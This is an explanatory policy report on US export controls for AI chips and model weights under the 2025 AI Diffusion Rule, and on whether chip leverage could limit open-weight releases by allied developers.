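# US chip exports, the AI Diffusion Rule and open-weight AI developers in allied countries

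## Model weights, AI chips and how US export control reaches abroad

Export controls require sellers to get a government's permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly to keep those chips from China. On 15 January 2025, five days before the Biden administration ended, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, published a much wider measure, the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", known as the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule rationed advanced AI chips by country over most of the world. It also put a new control on the weights of the most advanced AI models, which are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. This control did not cover weights that a developer published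 for anyone to download.

The Trump administration never enforced the rule and formally repealed it on 19 November 2026. It is still unclear whether the United States could use its control over chips to stop open-weight labs in Europe, Asia and the Gulf from publishing their weights, if those labs need the chips.

### Weights and release

During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers in a model until the model's output fits the training data. The finished numbers are the weights. Anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model or alter it. A model also depends on training data and program code, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) singles out the weights for policy purposes because producing them through training is very expensive and access to them lets someone else adapt the model to a new use.

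An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. The developer of a closed-weight model keeps the weights and offers access only through its own service or selected partners. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source", which in ordinary software means that outsiders get what they need to inspect, rebuild and redistribute the program. Many AI developers who call a release "open" withhold the training data or part of the code, so outsiders can use and change the model but could not rebuild it from scratch.

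The difference between open and closed release matters most when something goes wrong. A closed developer can block a user, patch a fault for everyone at once or withdraw the model. A developer that has published the weights can do little more than take down its own download page, since other people can keep using their copies and pass them on indefinitely. Built-in safeguards offer little help. Users can jailbreak a model (word their requests to get past its refusals) or fine-tune it (train it a little further on new data), and Özcan and colleagues describe the cost and effort as minimal. They also point to research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training, a change that standard tests often missed. Licence terms are hard to enforce. Meta's prohibited military use, but its open-weight models allegedly ended up in Chinese military work. Copies also spread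 quickly. By July 2025 Hugging Face, the main site where developers post open models, held more than 200,000 text-generation models, and five of its ten most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old.

Özcan and colleagues therefore conclude that a developer should publish an advanced model only once there is credible evidence that the risks are manageable. They acknowledge that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of an open-weight model, but argue against waiting for it because no one can reverse a release. The case for restricting release thus rests mostly on what future models may be able to do. Openness also has benefits, since researchers can study open-weight models directly and people with small budgets can build on them. The economic case for openness rests largely on analogy, because few studies have measured the effect of open-weight models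 themselves, and the estimates that Özcan and colleagues offer come from open science and open-source software in general.

Call any binding rule that forbids, delays or sets conditions on publishing a model's weights a release limit. Such a rule can take quite different forms, and they ask very different things of a developer:

- A ban keeps the weights private for good. The government behind it has to be able to hold the developer to it for as long as the model would be dangerous in public hands.
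- A delay puts publication off for a set time, or until some event, for instance until software makers have repaired the flaws that the model is able to find. After that the weights go out.
- A testing requirement obliges the developer to measure dangerous abilities before release. A model that passes goes out as planned, and only a model that fails stays private.

The proposal in *Beyond the Binary* would be a release limit based on testing if a government made it compulsory. Voluntary commitments, such as signing the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, are not release limits. The code, published in July 2025, advises developers of both open and closed models to take safety measures before release.

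### Counting operations and rating chips

The AI Diffusion Rule used the amount of computation spent on training a model as a proxy for how dangerous the model is, because officials cannot determine that by examining its weights. Computation is counted in operations, each roughly one addition or multiplication. The control on closed weights began at 10^26 operations, according to a summary of the rule by the law firm Mayer Brown, *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025).

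That number means little until one converts it into hardware. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip whose rated peak is 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. No training run keeps its chips at peak, because they spend part of their time waiting for data from one another. Suppose they reach 40% of it:

- 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 4 × 10^14 operations per second
- 90 days ≈ 7.8 million seconds
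- one H100 over 90 days ≈ 3 × 10^21 operations
- 10^26 ÷ (3.08 × 10^21) ≈ 32,500 chips

A developer would therefore need about 32,500 H100s running for three months to reach the threshold. Running them for six months would halve the number needed, and so would using chips twice as fast.

US export law measures the chips themselves by total processing performance (TPP), which is a rate rather than an amount of work like 10^26 operations. Mayer Brown gives the formula as 2 × MacTOPS × bit length, summed over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS are trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second, and the 2 is there because each step counts as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip is processing. For the H100, 2 × MacTOPS is 989 and the bit length is 16, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. Most AI chips can do more operations per second on shorter, less precise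 numbers, and multiplying by the bit length cancels that advantage.

BIS came to rely on total processing performance (TPP) after an earlier test proved easy to design around. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), BIS began controlling exports of the H100 and the older A100 in October 2022. Nvidia then made versions for China, the H800 and A800, by cutting the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. In 2023 BIS closed this loophole, in part by assessing chips on their TPP and performance density.

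US export controls now use total processing performance (TPP) to set limits for data centres as well as for single chips. A control that took effect in November 2026 applies when a data centre supplies more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies headquartered in China or in other places under a US arms embargo, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is the processing performance of about 760 H100 chips.

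### From a Taiwanese factory to a European data centre

The legal basis for these controls is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that the act covers exports from American soil, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country, and that it applies to both American and foreign sellers. BIS carries out the act through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which include the Commerce Control List. The list gives each controlled item an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Advanced AI chips have the number 3A090, and computers that contain them have 4A090.

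An item is "subject to the EAR" (Export Administration Regulations) if the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has jurisdiction over it. That does not necessarily mean a seller needs a licence, and BIS's *Part 734*, which covers the scope of the EAR, warns against confusing the two. Whether a licence is needed depends on further rules about the item, the destination, the buyer and the use.

A licence is BIS's permission for a particular transaction. BIS publishes in advance how it will treat applications, and this policy often matters more than the licence requirement itself. A licence is close to a formality under a presumption of approval and close to unobtainable under a presumption of denial. *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that a chip "ban" usually consists of a presumption of denial. BIS can also change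 the policy for an item. In January 2026 it moved sales to China of Nvidia's H200, the company's second-best AI chip at the time, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 740* defines a licence exception as a standing authorisation to export, under stated conditions, an item that would otherwise require a licence. An exporter who meets the conditions can ship the item without applying for a licence each time.

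Now take an Nvidia chip that a factory in Taiwan makes for a data centre in France. It need never touch American soil. The EAR do reach foreign goods with American parts, generally once controlled US content exceeds 25% of their value, or 10% for a few embargoed destinations. But a chip need not contain any American part to come under US law, because of the foreign direct product rule. This rule dates from 1959 and puts goods or technology made abroad under the EAR because of the US technology, software or equipment that went into making them. It now exists in several versions. The one for advanced computing has three conditions:

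1. The product is of a listed kind, such as a chip under 3A090 or a computer under 4A090.
2. It is the direct product of specified technology or software that is itself subject to the EAR, or it comes from a factory in which some essential piece of equipment is the direct product of specified US technology or software. Testing equipment is enough.
3. The seller knows that the product is bound for a covered destination. The text of the rule covers "any location worldwide".

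The chip for France meets all three conditions, since Nvidia develops its chips with US technology and the Taiwanese factory uses American equipment. It is therefore subject to the EAR in Paris, as it would be in Texas, but an ordinary French buyer needs no licence today. According to Morrison Foerster, after the November 2026 rule, licence requirements by destination apply to several groups of countries that BIS regards as security risks and to five others where it fears diversion to China. France is in neither category. The AI Diffusion Rule had imposed a licence requirement on the whole world, with exceptions for close allies. BIS dropped that requirement but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule. The US therefore still has jurisdiction over the French chip, and BIS could require a licence for it by amending its regulations.

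Washington has already used this reach on companies in friendly countries. In 2020 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to any firm that used US technology, software or equipment to make chips for the Chinese company Huawei. It later turned to high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need in quantity. Two of the three main producers, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean. According to CSIS, the United States used the same rule to cover their sales to China, along with those of the American producer, Micron. Both measures aimed to keep technology from China and did not concern what allied companies do with chips at home.

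Published technology and software are not subject to the EAR, with narrow exceptions for some encryption software and for files that let a machine produce firearms or their main parts. Technology and software count as published when someone has made them available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination, and posting them on an open website is enough.

### January 2025 to November 2026

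- 15 January 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives companies 120 days, until 15 May, to comply with most of it.
- 13 May 2025: the Commerce Department announces that it will not enforce the rule and plans to rescind it.
- 15 January 2026: BIS opens the case-by-case path for sales of the H200 and similar chips to China.
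- 12 May 2026: GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, addresses the 2025 announcement. The law firm Pillsbury reports the outcome: the order not to enforce was itself a rule open to review by Congress, while the AI Diffusion Rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations.
- 19 November 2026: the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) takes effect and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

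### The argument from chips to weights

An allied developer is one based in a country that is a US ally or close partner. Mistral, the French company known for its open-weight models, is a clear example. Developers in the UAE and Saudi Arabia also count, although the two countries are US partners rather than treaty allies and are not among the 18 close allies that Mayer Brown lists from the AI Diffusion Rule. They are included because both countries have negotiated with Washington over large supplies of AI chips, and the terms of those deals are direct evidence of what the United States asks for in return.

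Chip leverage is the power to change someone's conduct by granting, conditioning or withholding chips. The argument that the United States could use it to obtain release limits from allied developers has four premises:

1. Allied developers depend on chips that the United States controls.
2. US law allows the government to restrict the publication of weights by way of those chips, for example through a condition in a licence.
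3. Developers and their governments would believe a threat to withhold chips, and the threat would work before the weights are out.
4. Limits on allied labs would change what the world can download, and Washington wants such limits.

The argument needs every premise. A lab might depend entirely on American chips and still be legally free to publish whatever it trains on them. Timing matters in the third premise because a government that cuts off chips after publication can punish the developer but cannot recall the model. The fourth premise is needed because a limit could bind every allied lab and still make no difference to users if an equally good model is available elsewhere.

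## How the January 2025 rule divided countries and rationed chips

The AI Diffusion Rule relaxed its worldwide licence requirement to very different degrees depending on the buyer and its location. This created three groups of countries, often called tiers.

### The three groups

The first group had 18 members besides the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the official text of the rule, lists twelve in Europe (the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Ireland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden, Norway and Finland), five in Asia and the Pacific (Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand), and Canada. BIS gave two tests for membership. The government had to have measures against diversion, the onward movement of chips to buyers that Washington wants to exclude. The destination also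 had to be one where companies would use advanced AI in ways that served the common security and foreign policy interests of the United States and its allies. BIS did not discuss each country separately, so a government outside the group could not tell which test it had failed.

Companies in the first group could buy any quantity of chips under a licence exception, Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA). The buyer had to sign a one-off certificate promising not to pass the chips to a company outside the group without BIS's permission, and not to rent them to outsiders for training a model that fell under the new weight control. If a sale did not fit the exception, the seller could apply for a licence, and BIS would presume approval. The exception depended on ownership as well as location, so a data centre in Paris did not qualify if its ultimate parent company was in Abu Dhabi or Warsaw.

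Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, faced the tightest restrictions. BIS kept its existing rules for them and presumed that it would deny licence applications. It applied the same presumption to companies from these countries that wanted chips for data centres elsewhere.

Everyone else was in the second group. Fortune's *Nvidia lashes out at Biden administration sweeping last minute export controls* (2025) noted that this group included close partners such as Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel. According to the European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025), 17 of the EU's 27 members were outside the first group, including Austria, Poland, Portugal and the three Baltic states.

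Under this grouping, open-weight developers in France, Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea could buy chips without a limit, while those in the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Switzerland, India, Israel and Singapore faced one. Emirati and Saudi buyers had needed licences since October 2023, so for them the rule mainly added a limit on quantity. The change was bigger for buyers in the other four countries, who had not needed a licence before.

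Suppose two labs, one in Paris and one in Zurich, each wanted 20,000 H100s. The Paris lab would have signed the AIA certificate. Because the order exceeded 253 million TPP (about 16,000 H100s), the seller would have sent BIS a copy before shipping. For the Zurich lab, the seller would have had to apply for a licence and attach the purchase order. BIS would have presumed approval, but the order would have used up 40% of what Switzerland could import by licence in three years.

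### The allowances in H100s

BIS set its limits in total processing performance, so dividing each limit by the H100's rating of 15,824 gives the number of H100s it allows. Like the earlier calculation, the last column of the table assumes that the chips run for 90 days at 40% of their peak speed.

| Allowance | Limit in TPP ÷ 15,824 | H100s | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 ÷ 15,824 | about 1,700 | 5 × 10^24 |
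| Country cap, 2025 to 2027 | 790,000,000 ÷ 15,824 | about 50,000 | 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Country cap with government assurances | 1,580,000,000 ÷ 15,824 | about 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 |
| National validated end user, early 2025 | 633,000,000 ÷ 15,824 | about 40,000 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| National validated end user, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 ÷ 15,824 | about 320,000 | 9.8 × 10^26 |

The low-volume exception (formally Low Processing Performance) let a buyer outside the third group receive about 1,700 H100s each calendar year without a licence. The limit applied to the buyer's total purchases from all sellers, and the buyer had to deal directly with the exporter. Chips bought under the exception did not count against the country cap. According to the White House fact sheet that accompanied the rule, *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the exception covered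 the "overwhelming majority" of chip orders, especially those from universities, hospitals and research organisations.

A lab with 1,700 H100s would need nearly five years of continuous running to perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for the control on closed weights. In about three months, it could perform about a twentieth of that. The allowance renewed every January, so a lab that took it in full for three years would own about 5,100 H100s and could reach 10^26 operations in about 19 months, which is slow for a training run but possible.

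Larger orders needed a licence and drew on the country cap. All buyers in a country who lacked validated status shared this cap, and BIS would refuse further applications once they had used it up. Chips delivered before 2025 did not count, nor did chips that had broken down or left the country. Passing 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 32,500 H100s, so the cap of 50,000 would have been enough only if a single developer obtained roughly two-thirds of the country's allowance and could run the chips together. BIS wanted second-group countries to be able to develop any model "short of the frontier", and the cap fits that description fairly well for early 2025. It would have fitted less well each year, because the cap stayed the same through 2027 while the largest training runs grew.

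Because the cap limited total computing power, measured in TPP, it also allowed fewer chips as chips got faster. CH++, a Swiss non-profit that promotes science and technology, calculated that Switzerland's 790 million TPP equalled about 16,500 of the latest chips, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance*. That implies about 48,000 TPP per chip, three times the H100's rating.

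Data-centre operators could get chips outside the country cap by becoming validated end users, which meant that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved them in advance. The rule created two kinds of validated end user. A company based anywhere outside the third group could apply to be a national validated end user, with a separate approval for each country where it wanted to build. Its allowance began at about 40,000 H100s in the first quarter of 2025, then grew by 20,000 a quarter for a year and by 50,000 a quarter after that, up to about 320,000 in 2027. BIS set this schedule about 12 months behind the clusters that it expected the most advanced models to need. BIS explained in its answers to companies that these chips did not count towards the country cap. Several operators in one country could each have the full allowance.

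By the end of 2025, one validated operator in the UAE could have held 100,000 H100s, twice as many as all unvalidated Emirati buyers together could have imported under licence in three years.

Universal validated end users had to be based in the first group or the United States. One approval let them build data centres anywhere outside the third group, subject to limits on location:

- They could place no more than 25% of their total AI computing power outside the first group and the United States.
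- They could place no more than 7% in any single country there.
- American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s would thus have had to keep 500,000 of them in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 in second-group countries, with at most 70,000 in any one of them. That 7% share exceeds the ordinary country cap, so American companies might have supplied a second-group country with far more computing power than its own unvalidated companies could buy, though the local companies would have been renting it.

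### What validated operators had to promise

An operator paid for its larger allowance by accepting a long list of conditions. The copy of the regulation in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an online collection of AI laws and policies, includes the whole list. It covered much more than the safekeeping of chips:

- Operators had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest security standard for commercial cloud services, and have an accredited outside assessor confirm this every year. The rules on buildings went as far as banning windows in core server areas.
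- National validated end users had to send BIS a list of their current customers twice a year. Neither kind of operator could let its chips support Chinese military or intelligence bodies, or others that BIS might name.
- Operators had to end their dependence on advanced chips and networking equipment from companies in China and the rest of the third group. They also had to follow the American restrictions on investing in Chinese technology, even if they were not American themselves.
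- They had to make sure that nobody used the chips for activities that enable human rights abuses or the repression of democracy, including censorship and unlawful surveillance.
- They could use the chips only in their own approved facilities and could not resell them freely. They had to dispose of old chips in a way that BIS could verify.

BIS also required a count of the chips at each facility every six months. Operators had to keep records for five years and admit auditors. An operator that broke the conditions could lose its status in one country or worldwide, and BIS could refuse it licences afterwards.

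Some of these conditions protect the hardware, but those on investment and human rights do not, which makes them the most useful evidence in the rule for the argument about release limits. A Swiss or Emirati company would have had to change where it invested to receive American chips. If Washington could require that, a condition on what a company publishes would not be an absurd extension. The rule contained no condition on publication, although two of its conditions governed the training and storage of controlled closed weights.

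A company from the second group could become a national validated end user only if its government had an arrangement with the United States, and BIS could revoke the status if either side withdrew. A government could also double its country cap by giving assurances. In the regulation these were commitments to protect the chips in line with US security interests. The White House described the arrangements more broadly, as aligning a country's export controls, technology security and clean energy efforts with those of the United States.

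The rule supports only limited conclusions, for two reasons. The new administration dropped it before buyers had to comply, so it shows what Washington was prepared to ask for but not what foreign companies would have accepted. The conditions also fell most heavily on the second group. A lab such as Mistral, buying chips for its own use in France, would have had to do little more than sign the short AIA certificate.

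### The dispute over the tiers

The drafters' most concrete worry was smuggling. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited public reporting that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries without controls, and argued that only a worldwide licence requirement would let it inspect every risky sale. A second reason was that the most advanced models need very large clusters, so a government that controls large chip orders can influence where developers train them. BIS also wanted time to understand each generation of models and develop safeguards before the largest clusters spread around the world.

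These reasons support different parts of the rule. Smuggling is a good argument for licences, customer checks and audits, but it does not explain why every country in the second group got the same cap. Malta and India, for example, would each have been limited to 50,000 H100s. A uniform cap makes more sense as a limit on training or as pressure on companies to qualify for validated status, which BIS wrote that the caps would encourage. A generous cap would have given companies little reason to accept the conditions of that status.

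On the day the rule was announced, Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, Ned Finkle, called it a "regulatory morass, drafted in secret" and said it would do nothing for security and would weaken American companies abroad. Nvidia had a lot to lose, since it held more than 80% of the market for these processors, according to Fortune. Finkle also objected that the rule would control technology found in ordinary gaming PCs, but BIS had extended an existing licence exception to cover chips not designed or marketed for data centres. That exception applied everywhere outside the third group.

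The complaint about secrecy had more merit. The White House pointed to ten months of discussions with industry, Congress and allies, but BIS invited public comments only after issuing the rule, as export control law allows. Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order* quoted Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's reply to the economic objection, that the policy would protect national security without stifling innovation or American leadership. Neither side could prove its case, because the outcome depended on whether foreign buyers would accept the limits or look for other suppliers.

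The European Commission's objection, in *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, was partly that the EU cooperated closely with the United States on security and was an economic opportunity for it, "not a security risk". Members of the European Parliament added that the tiers divided the single market. Under the AIA certificate, for example, a German company that had promised not to pass chips outside the first group could not have supplied a partner in Poland without asking the US government. Science|Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions* (2025) also reported fears that the rule could derail plans to train AI models on European supercomputers.

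EU countries license and police exports nationally, but BIS did not argue that any of the 17 in the second group did this worse than those in the first. *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits*, an analysis by the Polish foreign policy institute PISM, warned that second-group countries might import the most advanced models instead of building their own. It also predicted that the limits would discourage leading first-group companies from building data centres in countries like Poland. The 7% limit was generous enough that this was less of a concern with the largest American companies than with smaller European ones.

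Switzerland complained that nobody had told it why it was in the second group. Economics Minister Guy Parmelin asked whether the Americans had security concerns or wanted to slow the country's development, Swissinfo reported. CH++ estimated that the 20 largest Swiss companies could easily use up 60% of the cap, or about 30,000 H100s. The low-volume exception weakens that estimate considerably. If each company had bought its 1,700 chips directly from exporters, the 20 could have imported 34,000 in a year without using any of the cap.

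For research, the worry was more about planning than an immediate shortage. Switzerland's Alps supercomputer had 10,752 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, each with a processor of the H100's class. A second machine of that size would have taken about a fifth of the national cap. The centre that runs Alps had enough chips at the time and was considering an upgrade between 2028 and 2032, a period for which BIS had not yet set limits. Marcel Salathé, co-director of the AI Center at the Swiss technology institute EPFL, said it was impossible to plan five years ahead without knowing whether orders would go through.

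Under the rule, Switzerland could double its cap through government assurances. Parmelin instead tried to get the decision overturned, according to Swissinfo. Switzerland later hired Akin Gump, one of Washington's largest lobbying firms, to help secure its access to the chips.

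## The control on closed weights and the exemption for published ones

The AI Diffusion Rule's caps on chips would have limited who could train a very large model, and a separate part of the rule governed where the finished weights could go. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added an entry to the Commerce Control List, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of any AI model trained with 10^26 or more operations, but exempted weights that the developer publishes. Most of the details that mattered to an open-weight lab were in the notes to the entry.

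### What the entry covered

Under the notes, the count of operations includes pre-training (the long first phase in which a model learns from general data) and all later training, such as fine-tuning. It excludes collecting and cleaning the data.

BIS worked through a small example that gives developers a formula. Take a model with N parameters, which is the notes' word for weights. Running one piece of training data forwards through the model takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working backwards to find out how to adjust the parameters takes another 4N. Training on D pieces of data therefore takes 6 × N × D operations. For a language model the pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model with 500 billion parameters would reach the line after about 33 trillion tokens:

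- 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.33 × 10^13) ≈ 10^26

Another note closed a gap in how training operations were counted. A developer could train a large model and use data it generated to give a smaller model much of the same ability. The note applied if more than a tenth of the smaller model's training used unpublished data from a single such source. The developer then had to add the operations spent generating the data to the smaller model's total. If the large model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent training it too.

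Suppose the small model took 2 × 10^25 operations and the large one 9 × 10^25. If the large model is closed, the total is at least 1.1 × 10^26 and the small model falls under the control. If the large model is published, the total is 2 × 10^25 plus the operations used to generate the data, which would normally leave the small model well below the 10^26 threshold.

BIS measured models by the number of operations used to train them because models generally improve with more training computation, and it committed to considering better metrics as they appeared. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because smaller models were already on servers around the world and foreign developers offered them too, so controlling them would have achieved little. Government experts expected the next generation to make dangerous activities considerably easier.

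Sending controlled weights abroad, or passing them to someone else within a foreign country, required a licence whatever the destination. The AIA licence exception waived this requirement for any recipient headquartered in a first-group country, even at premises in a second-group country, if the facility met the main security standards for validated end users. For recipients headquartered elsewhere, BIS would presume denial. The rule was therefore stricter about weights than about chips. A Swiss company could expect approval for chips until the national cap was reached, but refusal for weights from the start. BIS explained that a single leak could give a terrorist group the model's abilities permanently.

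The control did not affect access to a model through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers. The table shows how the rule would have treated a French lab with a closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, assuming no published model had yet raised the threshold.

| What the French lab does | Treatment under the rule |
|---|---|
| Installs the model on a German company's servers in Munich | Licence exception, if the servers meet the security standards |
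| Installs it in the same company's data centre in Singapore | Licence exception, on the same terms |
| Installs it on a Swiss bank's servers in Zurich | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| Lets the Swiss bank use it through an API | No licence needed |
| Publishes the weights | No licence needed, even for downloads in China |

The security standards required operators to keep the weights on dedicated devices and limit how much data could leave through each interface. Any interface fast enough to let out the whole model within six months had to be a narrow, well-defined API. For a model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each, this applied to any interface faster than about 63 kilobytes per second (10^12 bytes ÷ 1.58 × 10^7 seconds).

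### The data centre as a factory

A French or Swiss lab could have ignored all this if US law did not reach weights trained abroad. BIS therefore wrote a new foreign direct product rule. Older versions put a foreign chip under US law because of the American technology in the factory that made it. The new one went a step further:

1. An Nvidia chip made in Taiwan is already subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).
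2. The data centre that uses the chip is a "plant", and the chip is a "major component" of that plant.
3. Any weights under 4E091 that the plant produces are therefore subject to the EAR too, wherever they are going.

The United States would have had jurisdiction over a model that Swiss engineers trained in Zurich on European data. BIS argued that a stolen model is equally dangerous wherever its developer trained it, and that many foreign developers were using chips made with US technology. A lab could not have avoided the control by fine-tuning the model on other hardware. In principle it could have trained the whole model on chips outside US jurisdiction, but BIS believed nobody could perform 10^26 operations without the advanced chips it controlled.

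The rule made a lab's use of a chip the basis for US authority over what the lab produced with it. A limit on what foreign labs release would need the same legal basis, but BIS chose not to use it to restrict publication.

### The exemption for published weights

Note 1 to entry 4E091 excluded weights that were "published" as defined in eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, meaning open to the public with no limit on passing them on. Published weights were therefore also excluded from every provision that referred to 4E091, including the licence requirement and the new foreign direct product rule.

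BIS repeated the point in the conditions for validated end users. Paragraphs 7 and 8 restricted where operators could train and store controlled models, but the conditions ended with a section headed "Exemption for Intentional Publication", under which none of the provisions "apply to or prevent intentional publication of model weights, data, or code".

This clause is important to the argument about chip leverage, although it comes at the end of a long annex. Through the conditions, BIS offered chips in return for promises about conduct, and it had used them to ask for changes in investment and human rights practice. It could easily have added a limit on releasing weights. Instead, BIS expressly gave up using those conditions to restrict release.

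The clause covers only the standard list of conditions, so BIS kept some means of restricting publication. It could not add requirements to that list when it approved a universal validated end user, which had to be based in the United States or the first group. It reserved the right to add requirements for national validated end users, depending on the risks of the location. An Emirati operator thus had less protection than an American or French one. BIS gave no hint that it wanted to use this power against publication, which would have contradicted its reasons for the exemption.

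### Why BIS exempted open models

Those reasons depended heavily on the market in January 2025. BIS knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It judged the best open models to be weaker than the best closed ones, partly because open developers had used less computation and closed developers kept their most efficient methods secret.

BIS also found that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks "for now". Small research groups could study the models' safety and work on defences against cyberattacks, small companies could build specialised products such as translation applications, and governments could examine the models for dangers. Far fewer people can do these things with closed weights, because only the developer, companies that negotiate with the developer, and anyone who steals them can use them.

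The policy drew on a July 2024 report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, from NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications. BIS cited the report to support the exemption and a commitment to monitor open-weight models and consider action if the risks grew. NTIA thought the abilities of closed models were good indicators of what open ones might later be able to do. It recommended auditing certain closed models, especially those more capable than the best open ones, and making the audits compulsory where appropriate and where the government had the authority.

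Under this approach, officials would discover a dangerous ability in a closed model while open developers were still catching up. This is sensible, but the warning would be useful only if the government could respond in time. The AI Diffusion Rule gave it no way to stop a release, so BIS would have had to write a new rule before the next open model came out.

### How the threshold moved

BIS saw no reason to restrict a closed model if anyone could download a better one, because nobody would bother to steal it. Note 2 therefore let the threshold rise with the most capable published model. The new threshold was the number of training operations a developer would need to match that model on a range of widely used benchmarks, using the most efficient published methods. Closed models trained with fewer operations were exempt.

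Suppose a lab publishes a model after 4 × 10^26 operations, and the most efficient published methods could match it with 3 × 10^26:

- The threshold rises to 3 × 10^26. The lab's own figure of 4 × 10^26 does not count, so wasteful training cannot raise the threshold.
- A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations is now exempt.
- A closed model trained with 3.5 × 10^26 stays under control, even if it scores worse than the published one.
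- If researchers later find a way to match the published model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations, the threshold stays at 3 × 10^26. BIS specified that better algorithms should not lower it.

If a developer could match the best published model with 5 × 10^25 operations, Note 2 would have no effect, because the control starts at 10^26 operations.

Developers could apply this test themselves, using guidance from BIS or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. They could also ask BIS to classify the model. BIS did not name the benchmarks. *The Parting Blow*, a guide to the rule by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, suggested that developers might find the comparison difficult.

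Kimi K3, whose weights the Beijing company Moonshot AI published on 27 July 2026, shows how the test would work. BIS was not enforcing the rule by then, but 4E091 was still in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, in August 2026. K3 outperformed every other open-weight model, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, so it would have been the comparison model under Note 2.

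The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, as Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* announced, but it uses only a small part of them for any one token. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* puts the active part at 104 billion, which is the number to use in the formula:

- 10^26 ÷ (6 × 1.04 × 10^11) ≈ 1.6 × 10^14, or 160 trillion tokens

That is about ten times the 15.5 trillion tokens that Moonshot used for its earlier model K2, according to the consultancy blog Digital Applied (2026). If we assume that Moonshot used 50 trillion tokens for K3, pre-training took about 3 × 10^25 operations. Later training would have to more than triple that total to reach 10^26.

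On that assumption K3 would probably have left the threshold unchanged. The same is probably true if the calculation uses older methods, as one could argue it should because BIS did not want better algorithms to lower the number. Moonshot says K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, so matching K3 with K2's methods would take about 8 × 10^25 operations, which is still below the threshold.

BIS had described Note 2 as relief for closed models less powerful than the best open one, but the text compares the number of operations used in training. A closed model trained inefficiently with 2 × 10^26 operations would therefore have stayed under control even if K3 outscored it and anyone could download K3. As training becomes more efficient, the number of operations becomes a worse guide to how powerful a model is. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) points to newer designs that perform well with much less training,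 such as Google DeepMind's Griffin, which rivalled standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens.

US chip controls may have widened the gap, because they gave Chinese labs a reason to train efficiently while the US rule on weights measured danger by the amount of training. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) quotes Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, as saying that the company could not simply add computation, so it had to concentrate on research and efficiency.

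### Whether the control rewarded publication

A control that applies only to closed weights seems to favour publication, the riskier choice. The French lab in the table could not expect a licence to install its model at the Swiss bank. If it published the weights, the bank could download them, but so could the Chinese military, which is what the control was meant to prevent. Other parts of the entry added to the incentive to publish. A developer that published a large model could use it to generate training data without counting the operations used to train the published model.

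Developers also have commercial reasons not to publish their weights. A developer that publishes gives up the exclusive right to sell access to its model, and it could serve Swiss customers through an API without a licence anyway. A company that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model would be unlikely to give it away to avoid an export application. This argument is strong for the largest closed developers but weaker for a smaller lab whose customers insist on running models on their own servers. If those customers were in Switzerland or Singapore, publication would often have been the only dependable way to deliver the weights.

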